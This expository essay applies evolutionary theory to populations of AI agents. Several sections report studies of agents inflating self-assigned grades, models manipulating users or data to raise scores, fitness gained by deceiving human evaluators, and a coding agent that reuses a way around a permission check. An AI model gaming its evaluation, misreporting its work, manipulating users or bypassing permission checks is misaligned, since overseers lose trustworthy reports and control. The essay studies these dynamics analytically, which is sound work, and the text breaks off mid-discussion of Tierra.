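# Sources of selection pressure for populations of artificial agents

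## What selection is and what it needs

Selection is the process by which a population changes when differences among its members cause some to leave more copies than others. Charles Darwin described it in plants and animals, but it can also act on things that aren't alive, including AI agents. These are programs built around a language model that carry out tasks with some independence by calling tools, writing files and exchanging messages. Companies and hobbyists run many versions of these agents, keep the ones that suit them, delete others, and build new ones by editing what they kept. A population is a set of differing agents that people or programs keep, remove or copy. A variant is a version of an agent, or of part of one, whose difference can pass to a copy.

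A selection pressure is a systematic link between a trait and the number of copies its bearers leave. Suppose the agents at a firm come to write shorter answers over a year. Selection could have caused this if customers dropped wordy agents, a test penalized length, longer answers cost more to compute, or other agents stopped reading after the first paragraph. There may also have been no selection, if a vendor shortened every agent's answers at once or the few agents that survived a budget cut happened to be terse. Telling these cases apart requires some mostly simple concepts from evolutionary theory.

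### Three conditions

The usual starting point is *The Units of Selection* (1970), in which the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals vary, variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. He specified no mechanism of inheritance, so it could be cultural or genetic. He also didn't require resources to be scarce. Two bacterial strains growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster.

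The third principle requires fitness, the expected number of copies a variant leaves in a given environment, to be heritable. This is stricter than the argument needs, and Lewontin's later versions require only that the trait be heritable. Godfrey-Smith (2007) explains why in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*. If tall individuals have more offspring in one generation, and height is heritable, then average height rises in the next generation even if height no longer affects the number of offspring by then. The conditions used here are therefore variation, heredity and differential propagation.

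Variation among agents is easy to produce but not automatic. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) points out that models trained on the same data to reduce the same error score tend to converge, and proposes randomly mutating them as a remedy. Exact copying removes variation altogether. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), a study of whether small language models can reproduce with heritable differences, included populations with a mutation rate of zero, which no organism has. These populations copied themselves perfectly and stopped evolving. If an operator runs ten thousand identical agents, selection has no differences to act on.

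Heredity, the tendency of copies or descendants to resemble what they were made from, is often strong in software. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced family trees among about two million models on Hugging Face, a public repository, and found that licence, language and task often stayed the same from parent to child. But if an agent picks up a useful habit during a conversation and loses it when the session closes, there is no heredity for that habit, because successors cannot inherit it.

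Differential propagation can mean, for example, more downloads, more running instances, or more use as the base for the next version. How fast a type reproduces matters as well as how many offspring it leaves. Godfrey-Smith describes two types that each leave exactly two offspring, one after a day and the other after two days. The quick type multiplies by 2 per day and the slow one by about 1.41, so the quick type takes over. Deletion without copying is a borderline case. If an operator removes the worst half of the agents and copies none, each type's share of the population can change, but no trait has passed to a new generation. Godfrey-Smith treats such culling as a part of selection that is not enough on its own.

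Engineers design many software variants on purpose, and people often decide which ones survive. On Godfrey-Smith's account, neither fact prevents selection. Selection can act on variation that is already biased towards improvement, although it may then explain less of the result, and the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology.

### Units of selection, and the difference from learning

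The unit of selection is the thing whose copies one counts. One has to settle on a unit before counting, and for AI agents there are several candidates.

| Unit | How copies arise | How new variants arise |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (the numbers a model acquires in training) | Someone downloads or redeploys the file | Further training on new data (fine-tuning), merging of models |
| System prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation) | A developer pastes it into another agent | Edits by people or by a model |
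| Memory | An agent's notes pass to other agents or to its successor | The agent writes down something new |
| Tool or other code | Developers or agents reuse it | Bug fixes and rewrites |
| Lineage (a variant together with the versions derived from it) | One version serves as parent of the next | Changes of data, architecture or training method |

The choice of level matters because success at one level can mean failure at another. Lewontin describes a mutant of the mould *Aspergillus* in which an abnormal particle multiplies inside the cell at the expense of the normal kind. Selection among particles favours the abnormal kind, but selection among moulds works against it, because it kills any mould that carries only the abnormal kind. A note in a shared memory could behave the same way if it contained an instruction for every agent to copy it into each new project and made those agents worse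 at their work.

Philosophers of biology also distinguish the thing that is copied from the thing that interacts with the environment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* calls the first a replicator, which passes on its structure, and the second an interactor, which interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole and so causes some replicators to leave more copies than others. A system prompt is a replicator. The interactor is the running agent, which includes the prompt, model and tools. Users rate the whole agent, so a mediocre prompt can spread because it came bundled with a good model. Biologists call this a correlated response, in which a trait that was not selected for changes because it is tied to one that was.

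An agent can also change without selection. Training adjusts one model's weights a little at a time to reduce its errors. This is learning, and it happens within a single agent. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, calls training within one run "developmental", comparable to the growth of an organism, and treats whole trained models and their lineages as the units that evolve. Developers copy, modify, retain or abandon these models, or distil them into successors (use them to train new models). *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) gives the simplest formal picture of such a lineage, a tree with a pretrained model at the root, in which every other model has exactly one parent. Merged models do not fit this picture because they have two or more parents.

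One of Dalla Riva's experiments shows learning and selection working side by side. Very small models learned only to predict the next token, a short piece of text, in the programming language Lisp. Their training recipes differed in the fraction of the code that kept its brackets; the rest had them stripped out. A separate test measured how much better a model predicted properly bracketed code than code with its brackets shuffled. Models trained without brackets scored −0.002, those at a fraction of 0.1 scored 0.46, and those at 1.0 scored 0.78. When the test score determined which recipes became parents, the average fraction rose from 0.47 to 0.89 over 25 generations. This rise came from selection among recipes, because learning improved each model's predictions but did not change its fraction.

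This was a simple case, with one fixed test and orderly inheritance. Dalla Riva considers the assumptions more plausible in such laboratory populations than in commercial markets, where a model's success can depend on which rivals are present, the tasks keep changing, and engineers may alter the objective.

Learning and selection can also act together. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes Darwinian evolution, which is selection among existing variants, from Lamarckian evolution, in which later models or agents inherit improvements that earlier ones learned. An agent that writes a lesson into a file for its successors is passing on a learned improvement in the Lamarckian way. If several agents write such files and an operator carries forward only some of them, the operator is also selecting among variants that learning produced.

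### How fast a variant spreads

With exact copying and no luck involved, one line of arithmetic gives the change in a variant's share of the population:

new share = old share × fitness / mean fitness

In a hypothetical population, 10 percent of agents carry a system prompt telling them to ask a clarifying question before they start work. Each copy of this prompt leaves 1.2 copies per round on average, and each copy of the ordinary prompt leaves 1.0. Mean fitness is therefore 0.1 × 1.2 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.02, and the replicator update gives the clarifying prompt a share of 0.1 × 1.2 / 1.02, or 11.8 percent, after one round. Its share is 13.8 percent after two rounds, 21.7 percent after five, and about 41 percent after ten. It passes half in the thirteenth round and reaches 96 percent after thirty.

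A quicker way to calculate the shares is to track the odds of carriers to non-carriers, which are multiplied each round by the ratio of the two fitnesses. The odds begin at 1 to 9, and ten rounds multiply them by 1.2 to the tenth power, about 6.2, which gives 0.69 to 1. Because only the ratio matters, fitnesses of 0.6 and 0.5 would produce the same shares in a population that was shrinking fast. A variant's share can therefore grow while its absolute numbers fall.

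### Selection and change in transmission

Copying is not always exact. The geneticist George Price found an equation that covers both the sorting of variants and whatever happens to them on the way to the next generation. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, gives the common form:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is the value of some trait in each agent, z̄ is its average, and Δz̄ is the change in that average from one round to the next. Fitness is w, with mean w̄. The first term on the right represents selection. It is the covariance of fitness and trait, which is positive when agents with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term represents change in transmission. In it, Δz is the difference in the trait between a parent and the average of its own copies, and E averages w Δz over all the parents, so a parent with many copies counts for more.

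Here z is 1 for agents with the clarifying-question prompt and 0 for all others. The covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018, and dividing by 1.02 gives a rise of 1.8 percentage points, the same step from 10 to 11.8 percent as before. If a language model tidies each prompt while copying it and deletes the instruction from 15 percent of the copies, the second term becomes 0.1 × 1.2 × (−0.15) = −0.018. The two terms then cancel, so the share stays at 10 percent every round, although carriers still leave 20 percent more copies than other agents.

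Mutation bias is change that occurs because the copying process tends to alter variants in one direction. It can hide selection, as it does here, and it can also look like selection. A tidying model that inserted the instruction would make it spread even if the instruction gave no advantage. *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution* (2013) notes that the second term is zero when copying is free of error, but on Hugging Face it clearly isn't zero. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found that when licence, language or task changes between parent and child, the changes run in typical directions, regular enough that an ordering of the traits accounts for virtually all of them. A licence may therefore become more common there because of the edits people habitually make, rather than because the models that carry it are more popular.

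The same possibility is a problem for Lewontin's list. In 1985 he called his three conditions "necessary as well as sufficient", in a passage quoted in the book chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*. Godfrey-Smith reports a counterexample by the philosopher Robert Brandon, with twelve individuals who differ in wealth. The rich have more offspring, and wealth is strongly heritable, but children tend to be somewhat poorer than their parents. The next generation has exactly the same distribution of wealth, even though all three conditions hold. Godfrey-Smith concludes that defining selection and giving a recipe for predicting change are separate projects. He defines selection as change in a population due to inherited variation that causes different rates of reproduction.

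Researchers dispute how much the Price equation explains. Critics, including Martin Nowak and Matthijs van Veelen, call it a tautology that people mistake for a model. Frank, who has used that word himself, agrees that the equation is an identity, true of any two populations once one has specified which members of the second derive from which members of the first. He replies that it is valuable because it separates selection from everything else, but grants that the abstract equation lacks the information needed to follow a population through many rounds. For agents, it is therefore a bookkeeping method, usable wherever someone has recorded ancestry. Using it does not establish that copying took place, since *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) applies the same algebra to learning algorithms.

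### Drift

The covariance term can also be positive by chance. Change caused by chance rather than by differences in fitness is called drift, and it is strongest in small populations.

Suppose there are twenty agents and two carry the clarifying-question prompt. Each of the next twenty is a random draw weighted by fitness. The prompt's expected share is still 11.8 percent, but the actual share varies by chance. For an expected share p in a population of N, the variance is p(1 − p)/N, so the standard deviation here is about 7 percentage points, four times the expected gain. The prompt has an 8 percent chance of disappearing in the first round. With two thousand agents, the standard deviation is 0.7 points.

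Chance pushes in both directions while an advantage always pushes the same way, so the effect of an advantage can build up over time if drift does not decide the outcome first. Drift needs on the order of N rounds to carry a share across the whole range from zero to one. Over that time, a relative advantage s multiplies the odds by roughly e to the power sN. If sN is well below one, that factor is close to 1, and the advantage has made almost no difference by the time chance has decided the outcome. This is the reason for the rule of thumb in *Fruit of Preterition*, an essay on natural selection and agency, that selection can act on a difference only if s is at least about 1/N.

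For twenty agents the threshold is an advantage of 5 percent. The prompt with a 20 percent advantage exceeds it. By the standard approximation, that prompt has a slightly better than even chance of eventually taking over, compared with 10 percent for a prompt with no advantage. With an advantage of only 1 percent, the chance is about 12 percent, which is too close to 10 percent to distinguish from luck. The N in the formula is the effective population size, which can be far smaller than the number of agents. If a company runs a thousand agents from five configurations and selects among the configurations, N is closer to five.

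Some recent work studies drift directly in language models. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) put between 2 and 32 copies of GPT-4o or Claude Haiku 4.5 into a naming game. The agents chose among made-up five-character labels for an object and remembered up to ten past interactions. No choice earned a reward, so if a label took over, no outside reward had favoured it. The researchers shuffled the labels every time so that any preference for the first item on a list would not bias the result. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, used simpler statistical models of short word sequences and showed that vocabulary contracts when each round samples only a finite amount of text. Riis identifies this contraction with the Wright–Fisher model, the textbook account of drift. Selection and drift appear together in Dalla Riva's populations of small models, where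 selection lowered the average error only weakly and 96 percent of the generation-to-generation changes fell within the 95 percent range that Wright–Fisher sampling predicts.

A variant can take over a population through luck or mutation bias without being fitter. Repeating the run helps to rule out luck, which tends to favour different variants in different runs. It does not rule out mutation bias, which favours the same variant every time. Godfrey-Smith's test is whether differences in the trait helped to cause the differences in reproduction. With software, an experimenter can often check this by changing only the trait.

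### Fitness depends on the surroundings

The worked examples gave the prompt a fitness of 1.2, as though fitness were a property of the prompt itself. Frank stresses that natural populations contain no such parameter; we calculate it afterwards from how many descendants each individual left. The same prompt would have had a different fitness in a different environment.

Lewontin reports a very pure case of selection, from experiments by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues on RNA molecules replicating in a test tube. One mutant resisted a chemical that slows replication. With the chemical present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original type every 4.1 minutes. Without it, both doubled every 1.0 minutes. If the mutant began at 10 percent of the population, it would reach about 32 percent in just over eight minutes with the chemical present. Without the chemical, the same mutant would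 stay at 10 percent indefinitely, apart from random drift.

The contrast can be sharper for the clarifying-question prompt. Its fitness might be 1.2 among customers who like to be consulted, and it would then reach 41 percent of the population after ten rounds. In an automated test where nobody answers questions, some of the same agents would stall, and the prompt's fitness might be 0.9. It would then fall to 3.7 percent after ten rounds, or about two agents in a population of fifty, few enough that one unlucky draw could remove them.

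An agent's surroundings also include other agents. Lewontin thought that fitness commonly depends on the make-up of the population, and perhaps does so as a rule. The same might be true for agents. For example, customers may welcome the first agent that asks a question but lose patience when all of them do. An agent ecology is a population of agents together with the resources, people, rules and other agents on which their persistence depends. The text of a prompt determines, at least roughly, how an agent behaves in that setting, but not how many times the agent will be copied. It is disputed whether a population of agents could ever supply for itself the conditions it needs to persist.

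## Whether agents can supply their own selection pressure

Something has to settle how many copies each variant leaves, and it is tempting to say that no variant can do this for itself. Call anything copyable a pattern, whether it is a prompt, a set of weights or a habit kept in a memory file. The claim that a pattern cannot select itself rests on three premises:

1. By definition, the selection pressure on a trait depends on how many copies its bearers leave.
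2. That number depends on a process that makes, stores and deletes copies. The process might involve a manager with a budget, a script that ranks test scores, or a computer with free disk space.
3. A pattern determines at most how its bearer behaves. It does not determine how the process responds to that behaviour.

It follows that no pattern fixes the selection pressure on itself.

The first premise relies on a fairly ordinary definition of selection pressure. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) likewise describes selection pressures as forces that shape systems by influencing how they adapt to the demands of their environment. The argument depends mostly on the third premise. The clarifying-question prompt is an example of it, since the prompt spread in one setting and declined in another. Even a program that copies itself, an apparent counterexample, does so at a rate that depends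 on the machine that runs it and on whatever deletes it.

The conclusion concerns a single pattern, so it doesn't rule out agents that select one another. It also doesn't establish how much a pattern can contribute to the selection pressure on itself, and in some cases the contribution is large.

### Ten agents that grade themselves

Suppose an operator has ten slots for agents. Each agent grades its own work out of 100, and the operator fills the next round's slots with two copies of each of the five agents that reported the highest grades. All ten report 100. Some of them check their work and some don't, but because the grades are identical, they have zero covariance with checking or any other trait. If five of the ten agents check their work and the operator breaks the tie at random, the expected share of checkers stays at 50 percent, and the actual share drifts with a standard deviation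 of about 17 percentage points. If the operator instead keeps the first five in alphabetical order, the tie-break selects for names near the start of the alphabet.

Now suppose the grades differ. Five modest agents report their true accuracies, which are 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent. Five boastful agents have the same accuracies but add 25 points, up to a maximum of 100. Four of the five highest grades then belong to boastful agents, so their share rises from 50 to 80 percent in one round. Average accuracy also rises, from 70 to 78 percent, because the grades still partly reflect accuracy. Honest grades would have raised it to 82 percent.

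The one modest survivor, with an accuracy of 90, now has two copies. Both lose their places in the second round, while a boastful agent with an accuracy of 70 keeps its place. After the third round, every remaining agent reports 100, although some have an accuracy of 80 and others 90. The operator again has a tie, so selection stops.

The agents produced the grades, but the slot rule determined which agents were copied based on those grades. If a suspicious operator had kept the agents with the five lowest grades in the first round, the share of modest agents would have risen to 80 percent and average accuracy would have fallen to 62, even with the same ten reports. If the operator had ignored the grades, boasting could have spread only by chance.

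Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tried something similar with two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, although they trained each model on its own and did not select among a population. The models were trained to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarize news stories in a sentence. In one condition, each model's reward was the grade it gave its own answer. In another, the model still graded itself, but the reward came from an outside measure of accuracy. On summaries, Llama's self-awarded reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. A control model that did not grade itself and was rewarded by the outside measure reached about 0.20 on both reward and accuracy.

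The two self-grading conditions used the same prompts and differed only in whether the grade fed into the reward. On summaries, grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they affected the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't. Much of the inflation was therefore ordinary overconfidence, and the link to reward, which the experimenters had created, added the rest. Inflation also varied with the task. It was only about 0.20 on film reviews, and in arithmetic Mistral reached an accuracy of 0.75 while still inflating its grades.

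### When agreement sets the standard

Some training methods replace the self-grade with a vote. They sample many answers from one model and reward each answer for matching the others, so the standard comes from the answers themselves. In the replicator update, an answer's fitness is then its current share. Suppose 40 percent of the answers to a problem give one wrong result, 35 percent give the right one, and 25 percent give another wrong one. The first wrong answer wins because it was the most common at the start, with the shares moving to 46, 36 and 18 percent after one round and 73, 25 and 2 percent after three.

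This calculation leaves out much of how training works, but the same tendency appears in the research. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) concludes that such rewards collapse a model onto its initial majority answer, and that more random sampling changes only the speed of the collapse. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that with extended training, the model's self-assigned reward suddenly jumped as its accuracy on separate tests collapsed. The model had begun giving nearly the same final answer to every question. In an example from *Co-rewarding* (2025), a model reasoned correctly through a problem but then answered "0", which was wrong but matched its other attempts. Researchers have added safeguards, such as filtering out uncertain votes. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) judges that these reduce the bias but leave the reward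 tied to the model's own distribution of answers.

A population can therefore generate a standard from the mix of answers its members already give, without outside knowledge of which answers are right. But it still needs a rule to turn agreement into reward, and the trainers chose that rule. If the rule had rewarded rare answers, the same starting mix would have put the majority at a disadvantage.

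### Agents that design their successors

An agent that writes its own successor seems to have much more control than one that merely grades itself. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, gives this case a formal treatment. Biological mutations are small, random and roughly reversible, whereas an AI system could design a successor that has little in common with it. Harris therefore models evolution on an infinite tree. Each program branches into the successors it might design, and no program ever recurs. If y_n(t) is the amount of program n in generation t, then

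y_n(t + 1) = Σ_m Q_nm f_m y_m(t)

Here Q_nm is the probability that program m designs program n, and the sum runs over all possible parents m. The programs themselves determine Q by how they run. The fitness f_m is the amount of computing resources humans allocate to m's descendants. In this model humans can choose whether to run the successors a program proposes, but not which successors it proposes.

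Immediate fitness matters less here than what Harris calls the lineage exponent, the long-run geometric mean, across generations, of the average fitness among a program's descendants. For example, suppose two programs start in equal numbers. Program A has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Program B has a fitness of 1, and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. A's lineage makes up 75 percent of the population after one generation, but B's leads from the third generation on and makes up over 99 percent after ten. B wins because it designs better successors, and in doing so it substantially influences what the population becomes. But those successors are better only by the operators' standard. If the operators had given B's descendants a fitness of 0.5, the same designs would have lost.

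Fitness need not rise in this model, because a program could design a slightly worse successor, which designs a worse one still, and so on. Harris proves that fitness converges to the highest reachable value if fitness is bounded and every program has at least some fixed probability, η, of producing a "locked" copy of itself that only ever produces more locked copies. Suppose the highest reachable fitness is 2 and η is 10 percent. At least a tenth of the successors of unlocked programs are then locked, so the unlocked population multiplies by at most 1.8 in each generation, even if all its programs have a fitness of 2. A locked line with a fitness of 1.95 multiplies by 1.95, so it eventually outnumbers the unlocked programs.

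A weaker condition requires only that each program has a probability of at least η of designing a successor at least as fit as itself. This guarantees only that the long-run geometric mean of fitness stays at or above η times the highest reachable value, or 0.2 in this example. Average fitness can keep fluctuating. If fitness is unbounded, even locking cannot prevent a large fraction of the population from repeatedly having very low fitness.

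In this model, agents have the most power over their population when every program has the same fitness, because the population then changes only through what its members design. If 10 percent of agents have a trait and always pass it on, and 30 percent of the successors designed by other agents acquire it, the trait reaches 85 percent of the population in five rounds and 97 percent in ten, without any selection. This effect is mutation bias, and it deserves as much attention as selection from anyone worried about what a population of self-designing agents might become.

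Harris also considers fitness with two parts, one earned by real capability and the other by deceiving human evaluators. If evaluators allocate up to 8 units of resources for capability and are deceived into allocating up to 3 more, only a program that maximizes both receives 11. Harris proves that the population converges on the maximum of each, given locking, bounded fitness, and the further assumptions that capability and deception vary independently and that their contributions add. If effort spent on deception reduced capability, perhaps no program could reach 8 and 3 together, and the result would not follow. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement. Agents could still exploit flaws in the tests, but deceiving a human evaluator would bring no specific advantage.

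High fitness does not guarantee that an agent is useful either. If average usefulness is a continuous, bounded function of fitness, then under the same locking and boundedness conditions, expected usefulness converges to its value at maximum fitness. But if a single program of zero fitness could cause unlimited harm, the expected outcome could still be arbitrarily bad even as the share of such programs approaches zero.

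The model leaves out communication between agents, coalitions, merged code, and any adjustment by agents to what humans do. It also assumes that humans control fitness, an assumption Harris links to the fact that humans currently control computing resources. The model is therefore no evidence that human control will last.

### Agents that revise their own evaluator

*From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) defines recursive self-design as requiring feedback from an external task or utility function to influence which descendants survive. The closest match to this definition is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies its own code. But a definition cannot rule out a system that also does the evaluating. In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) distinguish three steps that such a system might perform: generating candidate changes, selecting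 among them, and committing the chosen change. They warn of "evaluator drift", in which the criteria for judging changes shift. If a system revises its evaluator using outputs that the evaluator approved earlier, each round can reinforce the evaluator's blind spots. To show how an unsafe habit persists, they describe a coding agent that finds a way around a permission check, stores it as a reusable skill, receives a high task score and uses it again.

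Human culture has a similar loop. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) describes how the beliefs people accept change which sources they trust, so they judge later beliefs by different standards.

Taking over the evaluator would give agents control of selection within their own lineage. Suppose ten lineages can each rewrite their own evaluator. Each lineage can then control which of its successors are kept, but not its share of the operator's slots. If every evaluator gives its own lineage full marks, the operator needs some other way to allocate the slots. A lineage could try to seize them by force or persuasion, but its success would depend on the operator's defences and on what the other lineages did.

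### Behaviour that changes the judge

An agent can influence an evaluator without rewriting it. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learning programs that improve their scores by changing the data they have to predict. A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by getting better at prediction, but also by changing its users' interests or driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict.

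Krueger and colleagues draw such cases as causal diagrams, with lines from a learner's action to everything it affects. A learner may have an incentive to influence anything that its action can affect and that in turn affects its score. If copying depends on the score, the diagram gains another step, from score to copying, and a behaviour pattern can spread because the behaviour it causes leads to more copies. The behaviour might do this by improving the work, flattering a user or corrupting a log.

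Their simplest experiment shows how copying can lead learners to use such a route. A learner predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, and receives a penalty equal to its squared error. The best prediction for both is zero. However, if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable on the next step. The false prediction adds about 0.25 to the expected penalty on the current step but removes the other number's variance from the penalty on the next. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, keeping up the false prediction lowers the total penalty from 2 to about 1.25 per step.

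Ordinary training does not lead learners to manipulate their future data through false predictions, because each adjustment responds only to the current error, which a false prediction increases. Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst-scoring 20 percent with copies of learners from the best 20 percent. This could lead to high levels of false prediction, even with the same penalty, because learners that had manipulated their data had low error when the copying took place. In a simulated news service, recommenders trained this way also caused earlier, faster and larger changes in users' interests.

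The proposed remedy, context swapping, is even more informative about selection because it removes the reward for a behaviour while leaving the ability intact. It moves learners between copies of the environment, so when a learner makes its data easier to predict, the next learner in that copy gets the benefit. Each learner can still influence the environment as much as before, but doing so no longer improves its own score. This removed the problem in the simple tests but did not work well in the simulated news service, so it is not a general solution.

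Influence over a judge therefore produces selection only if the agents who exert it benefit more than the others. If one agent in ten charms a judge into raising every agent's grade by 10 points, the ranking doesn't change and that agent gains no advantage. Selection also depends on who the judge is. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users and concluded that manipulation may emerge even if only a very small fraction of users reward it, and that it then targets those users. An agent may be able to find such users, but it doesn't control whether they exist.

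### Agents that alter their surroundings

In what biologists call niche construction, organisms modify their environment and so change the selection pressures on themselves or others. Beavers do this by building dams, and earthworms by altering the soil. *An introduction to niche construction theory* adopts Richard Levins and Richard Lewontin's description of the organism as both the object of selection and the creator of its conditions. This is the most direct challenge to the third premise, since the organism changes the process that selects it. An organism can also weaken the pressure on itself. *On Reciprocal Causation in the Evolutionary Process* gives the example of *Anolis* lizards, which seek out warm places and so partly counteract selection for cold tolerance.

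Researchers still disagree about how important niche construction is. *The Niche Construction Perspective* (Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues, 2014), which a prominent advocate wrote with a team of sceptics, reports that advocates rank niche construction with natural selection as an evolutionary process. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* points out that the underlying feedback has been part of evolutionary theory since Darwin, in cases such as mate choice and relations between predators and prey. Critics also object, according to *A variational approach to niche construction*, that the environments organisms construct can lower their reproductive success as well as raise it. This objection supports the modest claim about patterns: a beaver can build a dam without determining whether the dam will bring it more offspring.

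*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes coding agents such as Claude Code as niche constructors because they reshape the code on which they will later work. These changes can outlast the agent that made them, much as termite mounds can affect the local environment for millennia, an example given in *Niche construction as an emerging phenomenon* (2026). According to *Spatial structure*, a review of microbial communities, almost any activity counts as niche construction in the broad sense, so many biologists reserve the term for traits that evolved to modify the environment in ways that increase fitness. Coding agents fit the broad sense, but they would fit the narrow one only if their habit of changing code had spread because it led to more copies of them.

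Whether a helpful behavior could spread among agents depends heavily on who benefits. Suppose 10 percent of coding agents tidy up after themselves. Tidying lowers an agent's fitness by 5 percent and raises the fitness of whoever works on that code next by 20 percent. If agents always return to their own code, tidy agents have a fitness of 0.95 × 1.2 = 1.14 against 1.0 for the rest, and their share grows to 29 percent in ten rounds. If a scheduler assigns agents to code at random, tidy and untidy agents benefit equally, but tidy agents still lose 5 percent, so their share falls to about 6 percent. The agents behave identically in both cases, so the difference comes from how they are assigned to code. Assignment matters here for the same reason that context swapping worked in Krueger and colleagues' simple tests.

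*Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness* (2026) tested niche construction by simulated agents against a sham control. The agents used energy to release a chemical into their environment, while in the sham condition they used the same energy but released nothing. Over 20 runs of 50,000 generations each, the complexity of the agents' actions was the same in both conditions, 0.068 on the study's measure, and the predicted growth in complexity did not occur. The agents' genome had a fixed alphabet, so the result may have little bearing on agents that write software. But it does show that even persistent changes to an environment need not produce any evolutionary response.

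### Selection imposed from outside

Structure imposed from outside can also create selection on groups where there was none before. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) calls this ecological scaffolding. Rainey, an evolutionary biologist, imagines a pond in which bacteria need oxygen from the surface and can stay there only by clinging to reeds. One cell settles on each reed and grows into a mat. Each mat eventually becomes too heavy and sinks, and cells from a surviving mat colonize the empty reed. Because the reeds keep the mats separate, the mats differ from one another, and new mats resemble the old ones they descend from. This makes mats units of selection, although no cell has any ability to form a group that reproduces. A cell line that grows fast but makes a short-lived mat can now lose to a slower one whose mat lasts.

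Rainey also reports an experiment with two strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, identical except that one glows red and the other green. Researchers placed equal mixtures, which look yellow, in 60 wells. Every 48 hours they chose 30 communities and founded two new ones from each, using about 100 cells per new community. When they chose at random, the green cells, which grow slightly faster, took over every community within 35 cycles. When they chose the yellowest communities, the mixture persisted. The pressure to stay yellow came entirely from the researchers' preference, and it was strong enough to overcome the green cells' growth advantage.

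An operator could do the same with agents. If it runs them in pairs, a writer and a checker, and copies or deletes only whole pairs, it selects for how well the two work together. A checker that makes its writer look bad might score well alone but never be copied because its pair fails.

Scaffolding also poses a difficulty for the claim, because Rainey expects imposed structure to become internal. If experimenters keep selecting yellow communities, a mutant red cell should spread when its interactions with green cells keep the mixture stable, because its communities resemble their parents more reliably. In theoretical models, such interactions evolve and keep offspring communities similar to their parents even after the scaffold is gone. The 35-cycle experiment showed that selection on communities can work, but it did not demonstrate this later step.

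Rainey applies the idea to people and their personal AI devices. If a law required parents to copy the contents of their devices to their children's, each person and device would become a joint unit of selection, and Rainey expects that they would grow more dependent on each other until the law was no longer necessary. This is an argument from biology, not an observation. Even if it is right, the ability to reproduce as a unit and pass on traits is the part that becomes internal. A yellow community that no longer needs an experimenter to keep its mixture stable still needs fresh medium, and has no advantage over a green one unless something in its surroundings favours yellow.

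### How much of the claim survives

Agents can help produce the selection pressures on them. They can steer variation by designing their successors, and they can influence an evaluator or rebuild their working environment. But whether any of this makes them persist depends on facts outside them, such as who receives the benefit, whether the evaluator is open to influence, and what happens to agents that score well.

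The claim that an agent's fitness depends on something outside it is modest, since the same is true of beavers and every other organism. It is still useful for checking predictions. Someone who argues that agents will evolve to deceive people or resist deletion has to identify what would give deceptive or resistant agents more copies than others. That outside factor could be a human decision, but it could also be another agent's preference, or a shortage of memory that determines which agents persist without anyone judging them.

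## Competition for scarce resources

A population can undergo selection without anyone judging its members if making copies uses up something finite, such as memory, processor time or money. Suppose a disk holds 100 copies of a program that doubles its numbers every hour and 900 copies of a slower program whose numbers grow by half every hour. With unlimited space, there would be about three million copies of the slower program after twenty hours, although its share would have fallen from 90 percent to less than 3 percent. If the disk has room for only 1,000 programs, and a script deletes programs at random whenever they overflow it, the shares change in the same way on average, but the slower program drops from 900 copies to about 28 and soon disappears.

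The script treats both programs alike. The quick one takes over because it makes more copies, and because space is limited, those copies displace the slow one's. A limit can also change which traits selection favors. If processor time runs short before space does, a program that needs little of it has an advantage, even if it would lose when processor time is plentiful.

### Tierra

In 1991 the biologist Thomas Ray described Tierra, a simulated computer whose programs copy themselves and mutate while competing for processor time and memory (*Self-replication and Computational Universality*, 2025). Ray wrote the first program, an "ancestor" of 80 instructions, by hand. According to Ray (1995), the ancestor finds its own beginning and end, requests a block of memory for a daughter, copies its instructions into the block and divides from it. The daughter joins two queues, one for processor time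 and one for removal, while the ancestor requests memory for the next daughter. Random bit flips in memory create new variants.

Most of the early runs took place in a memory of about 60,000 instructions, enough to hold 750 ancestors. Two mechanisms ration processor time and memory, according to a 1992 issue of the University of Delaware's *Messenger*. A "time slicer" gives every program an equal share of processor time. When memory fills up, a "reaper" removes the oldest programs or those that have made the most errors. Ray included the reaper because programs would otherwise live forever and leave no room for new ones.

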